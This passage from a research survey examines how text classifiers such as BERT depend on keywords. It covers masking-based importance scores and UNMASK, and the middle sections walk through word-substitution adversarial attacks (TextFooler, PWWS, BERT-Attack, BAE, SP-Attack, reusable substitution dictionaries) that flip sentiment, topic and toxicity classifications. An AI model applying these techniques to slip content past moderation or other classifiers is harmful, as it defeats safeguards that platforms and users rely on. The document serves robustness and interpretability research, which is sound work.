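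*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler variant that counts how often the model's answer changes. This count is easy to understand, but it leaves out changes in confidence that don't change the answer, such as a fall from 99% to 51%.

### Texts with holes in them

All of these tests give the classifier text that nobody would write, so its confidence may fall because the text looks strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate this with a BERT model that learns to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone [MASK], which never occurred while the model was learning the task. The model's output for that input therefore depends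 largely on chance, such as the random numbers that training started from.

This randomness affects the importance scores. If the model is 97% confident that "dreadful" is negative and gives a lone [MASK] a 90% chance of being negative, the word's score is 0.07. If a model from another training run has the same confidence in "dreadful" but gives [MASK] a 30% chance, the score is 0.67, even though both models may have learned the same thing about the word.

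One remedy for models' sensitivity to missing words is to include texts with missing words in training. For each training text, the program adds a copy that has the original label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This made the models much less sensitive to missing words and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. However, the scores then describe the retrained model, which may use words differently from the original. In MASKER's tests, hiding random words during training alone changed how classifiers performed on texts from new sources. The extra copies also teach the model to guess from whatever words are left, even when 95% are missing and a person might be unable to label the text.

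### Filling the gap with a language model

Another option is to put a plausible word in the gap. A method called input marginalisation masks a word, asks BERT which words could fill the gap, and runs the classifier on each version. It then averages the outputs, giving likelier words more weight:

average = Σ p(w | rest of the text) · f(text with w in the gap)

The word's score is the difference between the log odds for the original text and those for this average. Kim and colleagues, who developed input marginalisation in 2020, reported that it identified important words better than leave-one-out did. Pham and colleagues reproduced the result but attributed it to the test, which also used BERT to replace the words rated important and so altered texts in the same way as the method. When they deleted the words instead, leave-one-out did best and input marginalisation did worst. They argue that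 comprehensiveness and sufficiency are biased in the same way, favouring methods that delete words because these tests also delete words.

Input marginalisation also gives predictable words a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on them. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for" its director, BERT gives "stepping" a 98% probability when that word is masked, so the weighted average over possible words is almost entirely the output for the original text. If BERT gives the original word a probability p, the average can differ from the original confidence by at most 1 − p, which is 0.02 here.

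Pham and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the weights in the classifier's output layer with random numbers three times. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" in one SNLI premise stayed near zero every time, even though each new classifier used the words differently. The problem is common, because BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of words in film-review sentences and 59% in SNLI.

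Filling the gap left by a word therefore measures only what the word adds to what its neighbours already suggest. If a reviewer walked out of a "dreadful" film, BERT may mostly suggest other unfavourable adjectives. The score for "dreadful" would then be low even if the classifier ignored every other word in the review.

Retraining avoids both predictable fillers and testing a classifier on texts unlike those it was trained on. Pham and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from every text in SST-2, trained new classifiers on what remained, and tested them on texts with the same kind of gaps.

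| Share of words deleted | Highest leave-one-out scores | Highest input marginalisation scores | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 10% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |

Deleting the top tenth of the words, about two per sentence, lowered accuracy by 18 points, while deleting random words lowered it by 3. This is good evidence that a few words carry most of what a classifier can learn about sentiment from these sentences. But the result comes from new classifiers, so it describes the data better than any one model's behaviour. Input marginalisation was again no better than leave-one-out.

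Filling gaps did help when many words were missing. LIME deletes about half of a text at a time, and having BERT fill those gaps produced somewhat better rankings in the retraining test. However, the new rankings matched the words that people had marked as important slightly less closely.

### Adding words to harmless comments

Inserting a keyword into a text that lacks it leaves no gap. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) did this with a BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. They first used a gradient method to find the five words that mattered most to the model in each toxic training comment, then averaged over all these comments to list the ten most influential words.

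They then inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments and masked the same words wherever they occurred in toxic ones. For comparison, they did the same with the ten words most strongly associated, statistically, with the toxic label, and with a published list of 13 identity terms that might trigger false alarms.

| Words | Rise in probability of "toxic" when inserted | Fall when masked |
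|---|---|---|
| Most influential in the model | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Most associated with the label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Identity terms | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Adding one word was thus often enough to raise BERT's toxicity score for an otherwise harmless comment. Whether that is a mistake depends on the word, because a human moderator might also object to a random insult. The low average for identity terms can also hide individual problems. For example, the classifier gave a comment objecting to something as "disrespectful to gay and all other people" an 85% chance of being toxic.

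Ebert and colleagues also found harmless comments that BERT had misclassified because of one fragment. BERT marked "fine with me . ck" as toxic, probably because people who disguise swear words often leave "ck" standing alone. It also marked "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic.

To check that the method could find a known keyword rule, researchers planted one in SST-2, making a pair of made-up words determine the label regardless of the rest of the sentence. BERT learned the rule perfectly. Grouping the test sentences by their most influential words put all 227 planted examples in one group with no others. Grouping by statistical association mixed them with many ordinary sentences.

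The same method showed that BERT often relied on the numbers in ratings such as "3 out of 10", which appear in at least 12% of real IMDB reviews. Ebert and colleagues call this a spurious correlation because the model can ignore the rest of the review. But a reader would also take "3 out of 10" as strong evidence of a negative review, so the rating is a genuine keyword by the definition used here. Statistics on single words don't identify it because "3" also occurs in favourable reviews.

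### UNMASK: removing a pattern but keeping the label

Deleting a word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a fall in the classifier's confidence is not enough to tell whether it was relying on the word or on the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava try to separate the two with UNMASK, an automated procedure that rewrites a text to remove a suspicious pattern without changing the correct label.

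The procedure starts by showing GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, batches of training texts without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns, such as the hypothesis containing "never", "no" or "not", and writes a line of code to detect each one. For MultiNLI, this produced 625 proposals from 5,000 examples. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172.

Next, the program tests whether each pattern is statistically associated with a label, and repeats the test on examples it held back. It measures the association by the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The program keeps the ten patterns that score best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision. It then checks whether the classifier favours the associated label even in examples where that label is wrong, and found that it did for all ten patterns.

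In the main test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern. The detection code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new version without seeing the intended label. If the label has changed, GPT-4o rewrites the example again. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its confidence in the label associated with the pattern falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

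By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained longer on more text, used six. The table lists half of the patterns and how much BERT's confidence fell for each.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall (points) | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
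| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | No | No |

Four of the ten patterns concern shared words or length, and the other six concern particular words. BERT used five of those six, and RoBERTa used only two. Both models learned from the same data, so a dataset's statistics aren't enough to tell how much a given model depends on keywords.

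Ravuru and Srivastava draw a similar lesson from the last row, where the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models. This evidence is weak because the test used only 27 pairs of texts. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's confidence by 7.4 points, about as much as removing negation did, but with so few pairs the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

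The rewritten texts have flaws too. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 inference edits kept the correct label, and the other five had mostly drifted towards neutral. In those cases a classifier should become less confident in the old label, which would inflate the measured effect. The detection code can also miss keywords. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example, the original hypothesis is that no one knows how to build pagodas in Nepal, and the new version is that temples "cannot use the pagoda form". The code counts the negation as gone because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot".

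Finally, UNMASK uses the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifier. For each label, the detection code splits the training data into examples with and without each pattern, and several existing methods use these groups to weaken the link between pattern and label. The retrained models were tested on HANS, a set of inference pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but often doesn't follow from it. The best method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52% to 65% and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by about one point. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74% to 79%.

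### Why sentiment classifiers passed the same test

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on BERT sentiment classifiers for IMDB and SST-2. The patterns it found were lists of sentiment words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful". Eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2 appeared in enough texts to be tested. BERT used none of these by UNMASK's standard. Removing a pattern changed BERT's confidence by an average of 0.7 percentage points on IMDB and 0.3 on SST-2.

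The test shows that BERT doesn't need those particular sentiment words when the text contains other evidence for the label, though it may still use them when they are present. The edited review has to keep its label, so it must still express the same opinion. For example, "The acting is terrible and I left early" might become "The acting is hard to sit through and I left early". If BERT recognises the new wording, or the other complaints in the review, it stays confident. In natural language inference, a rewrite can drop "never" and still contradict the premise, so a fall in confidence there suggests that the model depends on a word that the label doesn't require.

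Ravuru and Srivastava used a method called LEACE to erase information about the eight IMDB patterns from BERT's internal representations, and accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. This suggests that the model does use these words, although the paper concludes at one point that the sentiment models "have learned to ignore" them. LEACE can also remove related information, but a drop this large is consistent with a classifier that relies heavily on sentiment words in general and can do without any one group of them, as in the "Enormously entertaining" example. The sentiment results come from a single training run of one model.

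Toxicity classifiers behaved differently, even though insults are genuine keywords for toxicity, just as "terrible" is for a bad review. BERT and RoBERTa used all ten patterns that UNMASK found in online comments. Six of these were mentions of religious, ethnic or sexual identity, but derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's confidence in "toxic" by 67 points, though the effect of these words alone may be smaller because the edits often removed several patterns at once. In the human check, the original label was still correct for 49 of 50 edited comments. The classifiers evidently had trouble recognising a toxic comment without its usual vocabulary, whereas the sentiment classifier could still recognise a bad review.

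## How an attack finds and replaces the deciding words

Once an attacker has the importance scores, the harder part is finding replacements that change the classifier's answer but keep the meaning. Later attacks are usually compared with TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019, and many follow the same general plan.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's label probabilities. It first scores each word's importance by how much deleting the word lowers the classifier's confidence in its original label. If the deletion also changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler adds the new label's gain in confidence to the score. Suppose deleting "dreadful" lowers the confidence in "negative" from 0.97 to 0.40 and raises the confidence in "positive" from 0.03 to 0.60. The word's score is then 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, which puts it near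 the top of the ranking by importance.

TextFooler then skips stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical. Its stop words include "none", so it never replaces that word, however high its score.

TextFooler looks for substitutes, starting with the highest-scoring word that remains. It uses a table that gives each word a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that synonyms have similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest words whose similarity to the original word is above 0.7. The table has only one vector per word, so the lookup ignores context. In *BAE*, Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where this kind of lookup may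 suggest "broke" for "poor".

Two filters then remove candidates. The first rejects words that have a different part of speech from the original word. The second uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector, and rejects a candidate if it changes the text's vector too much. In the published pseudocode, this filter compares each new version with the text as altered so far, so several small changes could add up to a large one. The accompanying description, however, mentions the original text.

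TextFooler then runs the classifier on every version that passes. If any of them changes the answer, it picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the confidence in the correct label most, and moves on to the next word. An invented run might go like this:

| Stage | Text | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The plot is dreadful and I left early | 0.98 |
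| First replacement | The plot is frightful and I left early | 0.74 |
| Second replacement | The plot is frightful and I departed early | 0.45 |

The classifier now answers "positive", while a reader still sees a complaint.

The sentence filter removes some very bad candidates. For a review that called animated faces "very expressive", TextFooler chose "affective" with the filter and "diction" without it. But the filter can miss a loss of meaning, as when "melrose place", a reference to the television series, became "melrose spot". It also did little to stop the attack. With the filter, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% on MR and 4.0% on SNLI, compared with 6.2% and 3.6% without it.

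TextFooler's released code is also less strict than the paper. According to TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, the code accepts words with a similarity as low as 0.5, not 0.7, and allows swaps between nouns and verbs. Some of TextFooler's success may therefore come from looser synonyms than the paper describes.

### Ranked words and random words

To measure how much the ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues repeated the attack on BERT but chose the words to replace at random. They kept the share of changed words and the replacement procedure the same.

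| | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of words changed | 16.7% | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| Accuracy before the attack | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy after changing random words | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy after changing the ranked words | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |

On MR, changing the ranked words reversed 87% of BERT's correct decisions, compared with 21% for random words. The gap was about as wide on AG News (87% and 14%) and SNLI (96% and 34%). The attack changed only three or four words in an average MR sentence. This is strong evidence of keyword dependence, because changing the same number of random words reversed far fewer decisions. It isn't evidence that the dependence is a mistake, since a reader also relies more on "dreadful" than on "plot".

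The order in which an attack changes words matters less when the number of changes can vary. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested three orders on MultiNLI, where BERT's accuracy before the attack was 85.1%. Accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when it used a random order, and 27.2% when it started with the least important words. The average share of words changed was 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0%, respectively. In an 11-word hypothesis, each of these averages is about one to two words.

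A word with a low importance score can still be a good target for an attack. The score measures the effect of removing the word from the classifier's input, but a substitution also adds a new word with its own effect.

### Why a near-synonym can change the answer

The 19-word naive Bayes review makes it possible to calculate both effects. Without the strong word, the other 18 words add 0.88 to the log odds of "positive". A supposed synonym that is three times likelier in negative reviews then adds −log 3, or −1.10:

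0.88 − 1.10 = −0.22

The odds of "positive" are now 0.80 to 1, a probability of about 45%, so the classifier outputs "negative". Removing the strong word lowers the probability only to 71%, and adding the new word lowers it from there to about 45%.

A rare word can have a negative weight even if it means nearly the same as a strong positive word. It might occur only four times in the training data, three of them in negative reviews. Even if reviewers used the word equally often in praise and complaint, chance would put at least three of the four occurrences in negative reviews 31% of the time. Human readers have seen the word in many other texts, so they don't have to infer its meaning from four reviews.

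The attack can also try many replacement words. If one candidate in ten has a sufficiently misleading weight and 20 candidates pass the filters, the chance that at least one of them works is 88%, assuming that their weights are independent. The attack can therefore succeed even if the classifier weights most synonyms accurately, because one bad estimate among the candidates is enough.

BERT has no fixed weight for each word and was originally trained on a great deal of other text, so this calculation is only an analogy for BERT. But some real attacks look much like it. One MR reviewer complained that characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" were "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed this to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged from reality", and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in sequence, switched its classification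 from negative to positive. Reviewers commonly criticise films as "contrived" but not as "engineered". A reader can still recognise the complaint from "estranged from reality".

### Other ways to choose and replace words

Later attacks differ from TextFooler mainly in how they score words and where they look for replacements. The table also includes PWWS, an attack from the same year as TextFooler.

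| Attack | How it tests a word's importance | Where replacements come from |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Deletes the word | Nearest words in a table of vectors |
| PWWS | Substitutes an unknown-word marker, then also tries the best synonym | WordNet, a large lexical database, and names of the same type |
| BERT-Attack | Masks the word | BERT's suggestions when it can see the original word |
| BAE | Deletes the word | BERT's suggestions when it can't see the original word |

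Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, designed PWWS to take both the lost word and its replacement into account. For each word i, the program calculates the saliency Sᵢ, which is how far the confidence in the correct label falls when an unknown-word marker takes the word's place. It also tries every synonym and records ΔPᵢ, the largest fall that any of them causes. The word's place in the order depends on the product

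Hᵢ = [e^(Sᵢ) / Σ e^(Sₖ)] · ΔPᵢ

Suppose one word has a saliency of 0.42 and its best synonym lowers the confidence by 0.05, while another has a saliency of 0.02 and its best synonym lowers the confidence by 0.10. PWWS replaces the second word first because its synonym is twice as effective, while the first word's saliency term is only e^0.40, or about 1.5, times as large.

Ren and colleagues compared several orders for replacing words in IMDB reviews. They tested them on a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words and was 86.6% accurate before the attack.

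| Order of replacement | Accuracy under attack | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|
| From the first word to the last | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| By saliency alone | 9.6% | 14.4% |
| By saliency and best synonym (PWWS) | 5.5% | 3.8% |

Ranking by saliency alone was hardly better than starting at the beginning of the review. In TextFooler's test, Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that the random attack could change, whereas here each attack could continue until it succeeded. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. All three orders in the table also used the most damaging synonym for each word. An attacker who knows which word decides the answer gains little without an effective substitute for it.

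PWWS also replaces names. It chooses a common name of the same type, such as another place, that doesn't occur in the training texts with the correct label. The new name isn't a synonym, and in topic classification it can be a good reason to choose a different label, so some of these changes may remove genuine keywords and add new ones.

In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a reviewer gave a film 1/10 and explained that this was the lowest possible score. PWWS changed "10" to "7", and the convolutional network's prediction switched from "negative" with 83% confidence to "positive" with 90% confidence, even though 1/7 is still a terrible rating. As with the ratings that Ebert and colleagues studied, the classifier relied on the number, but here it evidently did not work out the score.

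BERT-Attack and BAE both use BERT to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. BERT-Attack leaves the original word in the sentence when BERT makes its suggestions, because otherwise a suggestion may fit the grammar but change the meaning. Li and colleagues point out that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. They also found that BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack removes antonyms using a dictionary. In one favourable IMDB review, the attack changed "highly recommend" to "inordinately recommend", and BERT classified the altered review as negative.

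On IMDB, BERT-Attack lowered the classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, or about nine in an average review. Li and colleagues concluded that the classifier, unlike human readers, judges a long text by only a few words. The result doesn't establish that the classifier uses so few words, because an attack searches for a small change that reverses the decision and stops when it finds one. The model may have used many other words as well, but not strongly enough to outweigh the change.

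BAE hides the original word and takes BERT's 50 best suggestions for the gap, so a replacement is more likely to change the meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that BERT may suggest "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore discards antonyms in sentiment tasks. It also discards any version whose sentence similarity to the original is below 0.8.

BAE can also add words. It puts a mask next to an important word and BERT fills it in, so every original word stays in place. On MR, replacing words lowered BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, and adding words lowered it to 32.1%. Adding words worked better than replacing them against BERT on all seven datasets that Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. In one example, the attack changed "This film offers many delights and surprises" to "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". BERT classified the new sentence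 as negative, even though the attack had kept the favourable words and added two more.

The naive Bayes calculation doesn't easily account for this. Keeping the strong word and adding one that is three times more likely in negative reviews would leave the probability of "positive" at 94%. In BERT, an extra word can also change the effect of its neighbours, so an attack can weaken a keyword without removing it. But the comparison partly reflects BAE's filter, which probably rejects fewer additions than replacements because a text that keeps all its original words scores high on sentence similarity.

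### How often one word is enough

Attacks can change several words, but one is often enough. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted how many successful attacks on BERT changed a single word. CLARE, the third attack in the table, also uses a language model to propose changes.

| Attack | One-word share of successes, AG News | One-word share of successes, MR |
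|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

Many of the successful changes also used the same words. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made BERT classify business news as technology news. The word is reasonable evidence for a technology story, but a reader wouldn't reclassify an article about company profits because of it.

Xu and colleagues therefore measured what each word can do when it enters a text. For a word w, they define κ(w) as the share of correctly classified texts in which w can change the classifier's answer by replacing some single word. Their measure of the whole classifier's robustness, ρ, is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position changes the answer. The two are related by

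ρ = 1 − average of κ(w) over the vocabulary

Suppose a vocabulary has four words that can change the answer for 40%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the texts. The average κ is 15%, so ρ is 85%.

Calculating κ exactly is slow because a 43-word news item and a 30,000-word vocabulary give about 1.3 million altered versions to test. Xu and colleagues calculated it for BERT, using 197 hours of processor time on AG News and 115 on MR. They found that 95% of vocabulary words could each change the answer for at least 6.5% of AG News items and 12.4% of MR sentences. For the top 0.1%, about 30 words, the figures reached 38.7% and 49.4%. Overall, ρ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR.

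These figures overstate how often BERT is wrong, because κ doesn't account for changes in meaning. Replacing "dreadful" with "superb" would count towards the κ of "superb", even though BERT's new answer would be right. A high κ therefore identifies a keyword but doesn't show whether it is genuine or spurious.

To make an attack practical, Xu and colleagues use a shortcut. The program masks one position k at a time and calculates the gradient, which measures how the log of the correct label's probability responds to small changes in the vector at that position. It then estimates the effect of placing any word w there:

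log p(with w) ≈ log p(with the mask) + gradient · (vector of w − vector of the mask)

One calculation per position gives a rough estimate for every word in the vocabulary, so the program needs to test only the most promising ones on the classifier itself.

SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries them in different positions. It collects up to 50 versions that change the classifier's answer and picks the best by similarity and fluency. Counting only versions with a sentence similarity above 0.8, it succeeded on 82.7% of correctly classified AG News items and 93.5% of MR sentences. Under the same rule, TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% and 72.4%, even though it can change several words. SP-Attack needs the gradients, so it suits someone with access to the model, who could then pass the list of 50 words to people without access.

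The success of such a short list implies that keyword dependence extends to words from outside the text. A few of them can outweigh whatever evidence the text contains.

BERT can become less vulnerable to single-word changes and stay about as accurate. Xu and colleagues retrained it on texts that had one word changed but kept their original labels. SP-Attack's success rate fell from 82.7% to 33.7% on AG News and from 93.5% to 61.8% on MR, while accuracy on unaltered texts changed by less than one point. But part of the improvement was limited to the training texts. On MR, estimated ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% for texts that BERT had trained on, and from 77.2% to 83.1% for new ones.

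### An attack with a ready-made dictionary

If the same substitutions work in many texts, an attacker can collect them in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) did this for IMDB reviews in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*. They started with the 200 most frequent words that were neither stop words nor names, and used a modified version of TextFooler to attack reviews containing them. They recorded which substitutions changed the classifier's answer, and in which direction.

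The program then scores each substitution by how far it lowers the classifier's confidence, how much it contributes according to an adapted version of LIME, and how often it has succeeded, with a penalty if it changes the meaning too much. To attack a new review, the program gets the classifier's label for it and opens the dictionary for that label, positive or negative. It applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label changes, up to a limit of 30, and then undoes any that were unnecessary.

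The attack succeeded on 98.51% of reviews with an average of 29.11 queries (runs of the target classifier). After 2,000 earlier attacks had helped adjust the scores, it succeeded on 99.70% with 27.49 queries. In the same comparison, TextFooler succeeded on 99.01% with 106.73 queries. Jin and colleagues counted 1,134 queries per IMDB review for TextFooler, so query counts from different papers are not directly comparable.

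The low query count also leaves out the preparation. Enhos and colleagues estimate that building a full dictionary for IMDB involves scoring about 250,000 word-replacement pairs. They treat this as one-time work, which an attacker can do on a different model. With a dictionary from a similar model and the same 2,000 earlier attacks, the attack succeeded 99.29% of the time, using 30.01 queries on average.

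The dictionary's success suggests that the classifier treats many keywords much the same way across reviews. If the effect of "brilliant" depended mostly on the rest of the review, a substitution that worked in one review would often fail in another. But BERT may have relied unusually heavily on single words in this experiment, because Enhos and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 1,000 reviews, compared with the 25,000 in the IMDB training set. They also tested the method only on positive and negative film reviews, so the result may not carry over to news topics or inference.

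The dictionaries for the two directions have little in common. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" is effective at turning a positive answer negative, but replacing "brainy" with "brilliant" is less useful against negative reviews. Fewer than 7% of the substitutions in one direction were reversals of substitutions in the other. Enhos and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to word frequency. Reviewers often write "brilliant" and rarely write "brainy", so an attacker seldom has the chance to make the reverse swap, even though in a naive Bayes classifier it would exactly reverse the effect on the log odds. This fits the earlier explanation that attacks often work by replacing a common keyword with a word that was rare in the classifier's training data.

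Dictionaries also carry over to other models better than finished texts do. Jin and colleagues found that a convolutional network still correctly classified 84.1% of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT. Attacks using the dictionary that Enhos and colleagues built from BERT fooled a convolutional network on 96.77% of reviews, with an average of 35 queries. An attacker can try many replacements from a dictionary but gets only one try with a finished text. Enhos and colleagues also found that the best replacement for each word differs between models, though the models may still share many vulnerable words.

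Unnatural wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for these attacks to succeed, though it may make success more likely. Enhos and colleagues tested its role by measuring how predictable the word pairs were in 500 altered sentences. BERT classified many very unusual sentences correctly and misclassified several ordinary-looking ones.

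## What people can classify when keywords are hidden

Unlike a replacement word, a mask adds no new evidence, so it is easier to work out how well anyone could still classify masked text.

### The best guess from the remaining words

Many different reviews look the same once a program has masked their keywords. Suppose that 60% of the reviews that become "The plot is [MASK]" were negative. Someone who sees only the masked version can't do better than to answer "negative" every time, which is right 60% of the time. Averaged over all masked texts m, the highest possible accuracy is

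best accuracy = Σ P(m) · max P(y | m)

where P(m) is the share of texts that look like m after masking, and max P(y | m) is the probability of the most likely label for them. The limit is the same for a person, BERT and an LLM, provided that none of them knows the original text. A lucky reader can beat it on a few texts, but not on average over many.

If praise and complaints are equally common among these reviews, both readers and classifiers will get half of them wrong once the keywords are masked. Even a classifier that was right about every original review would fall from 100% to 50% accuracy. That drop doesn't indicate a flaw in the classifier, because the mask removed the evidence needed to tell praise from complaints.

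The topic of "Liverpool beat Everton 2-0 at Anfield" is harder to hide. If the team names are masked, the score still points to sport. Many readers will recognise Anfield as a football ground even when the score is masked too. Even "[MASK] beat [MASK] [MASK] at [MASK]" suggests a match, though it could also come from a report on an election.

Suppose that each news item has four words that each identify its topic, and each review has one word that identifies its sentiment. If a program masks each word with probability 0.5, at least one of the four topic words stays visible in 94% of the news items. Guessing among four equally common topics for the remaining items raises the best possible accuracy to 95%. The sentiment word stays visible in only half of the reviews, and guessing between two equally common sentiments for the other half raises the best possible accuracy to 75%. Someone who chooses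 which words to mask has to hide all four topic words in a news item but only one word in a review.

Real texts follow the same pattern. In *The Explanation Game* (2020), a simple word-counting classifier given ten random words from each text correctly classified about 91% of AG News items but only 67% of IMDB reviews. The reviews are also much longer, so ten words are a smaller share of them.

### Masking the reasons for a model's answer

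Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, tested people on beer reviews after hiding the rationale, meaning the words a model had selected as the reasons for its answer. Each text contained only the reviewer's comments on how the beer looked, and the label was whether the reviewer liked its appearance. One favourable review describes "a huge tan head that gradually collapses, leaving thick lacing" (lacing is the foam that clings to the glass). A good rationale would be "huge tan head" and "thick lacing".

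The study compared two ways of selecting the words. The older method, which Lei and colleagues published in 2016, trains two networks together. One selects words, and the other classifies the text from those words alone. Nothing prevents the selector from leaving out useful words. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network that classifies the text from the unselected words, and they trained the selector to make this network fail. They also gave the selector a preliminary classification of the whole text. Both methods selected about eight words per review.

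Yu and colleagues replaced each selected word with an asterisk and shuffled the texts from the two methods together so that the two evaluators couldn't tell which method had produced a text. Each evaluator guessed the sentiment of every text, then said whether the visible words had been sufficient or the guess was random. They had to guess first because people who can answer "unknown" straight away may do so to save time. If the asterisks hid all the evidence, about 50% of the guesses should be right.

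| | Older method | Three-network method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of guesses that evaluators called random | 43.5% | 54.0% |
| Evaluators' accuracy on all texts | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Evaluators' accuracy where they found the text sufficient | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy of a model trained on the unselected words | 74.6% | 73.6% |

The three-network method hid more of what people needed, and the difference in how often they guessed randomly was statistically significant. The table implies that when evaluators said they were guessing, they were right 56% of the time with the older method and 51% with the newer one, so they could tell fairly well when they had too little information. But when they thought the text was sufficient, they were wrong about a third of the time.

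In the last row, a trained model was right about 74% of the time without the selected words, so the remaining words must have contained more evidence than the evaluators found. Accuracy near 50% therefore shows that these readers could no longer find the evidence, but it doesn't prove that none was left. The model had the advantage of training on thousands of beer reviews, from which it could have learned, for instance, which kinds of beer tend to get good ratings.

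A trained model can also learn from the position of the masks. Yu and colleagues imagine a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. Even if the selected words mean nothing, a model can infer the label from their position. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) suggests there may be a similar leak in e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people marked the words that explained each label. The annotators had different instructions for different labels, and a model that saw only the marked words almost always predicted the label correctly.

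There were only two evaluators, so the human results could depend heavily on individual habits. On a sample of 50 texts, the two agreed 76% of the time about whether a guess was random, compared with the 50% expected if both had answered by coin toss. The paper doesn't give the total number of texts. It also doesn't give the evaluators' accuracy on unmasked reviews, so some of their mistakes may have come from unfamiliar beer vocabulary rather than the asterisks.

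Other work supports the finding that evidence of sentiment is hard to remove completely. *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?* (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite Amazon reviews to remove the sentiment and keep the rest. A classifier still identified the original sentiment 75.7% of the time. Human editors did about as well as GPT-4 at removing it.

### Showing people only the selected words

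People often need very few words to classify a long review. In *Learning to Explain* (2018), crowd workers saw ten words from each of 500 IMDB reviews, or about 5% of an average review. A method called L2X had selected the words to be as informative as possible about a model's answer. The workers' answers matched the model's 84.4% of the time. For comparison, the paper cites an earlier study in which people who read whole reviews were 83.3% accurate.

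People's measured accuracy depends on how a study scores those who can't decide. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) left out undecided answers and reported 83% accuracy for words selected by L2X and 90% for words selected by its own method, AIM. *MAIRE* (2020) counted undecided answers as errors and reported 70% for L2X, though it used just ten reviews. Studies measuring how much evidence survives should count undecided answers, because we would expect people to be undecided when the evidence is gone.

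Extracted words can also fail to show how a reviewer weighed good points against bad ones. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) discusses a film review that criticises the acting and script but praises the soundtrack. VMASK, a method that only highlights important words, picked out both "junk" and "enjoy", so the overall verdict was unclear from the highlighted words.

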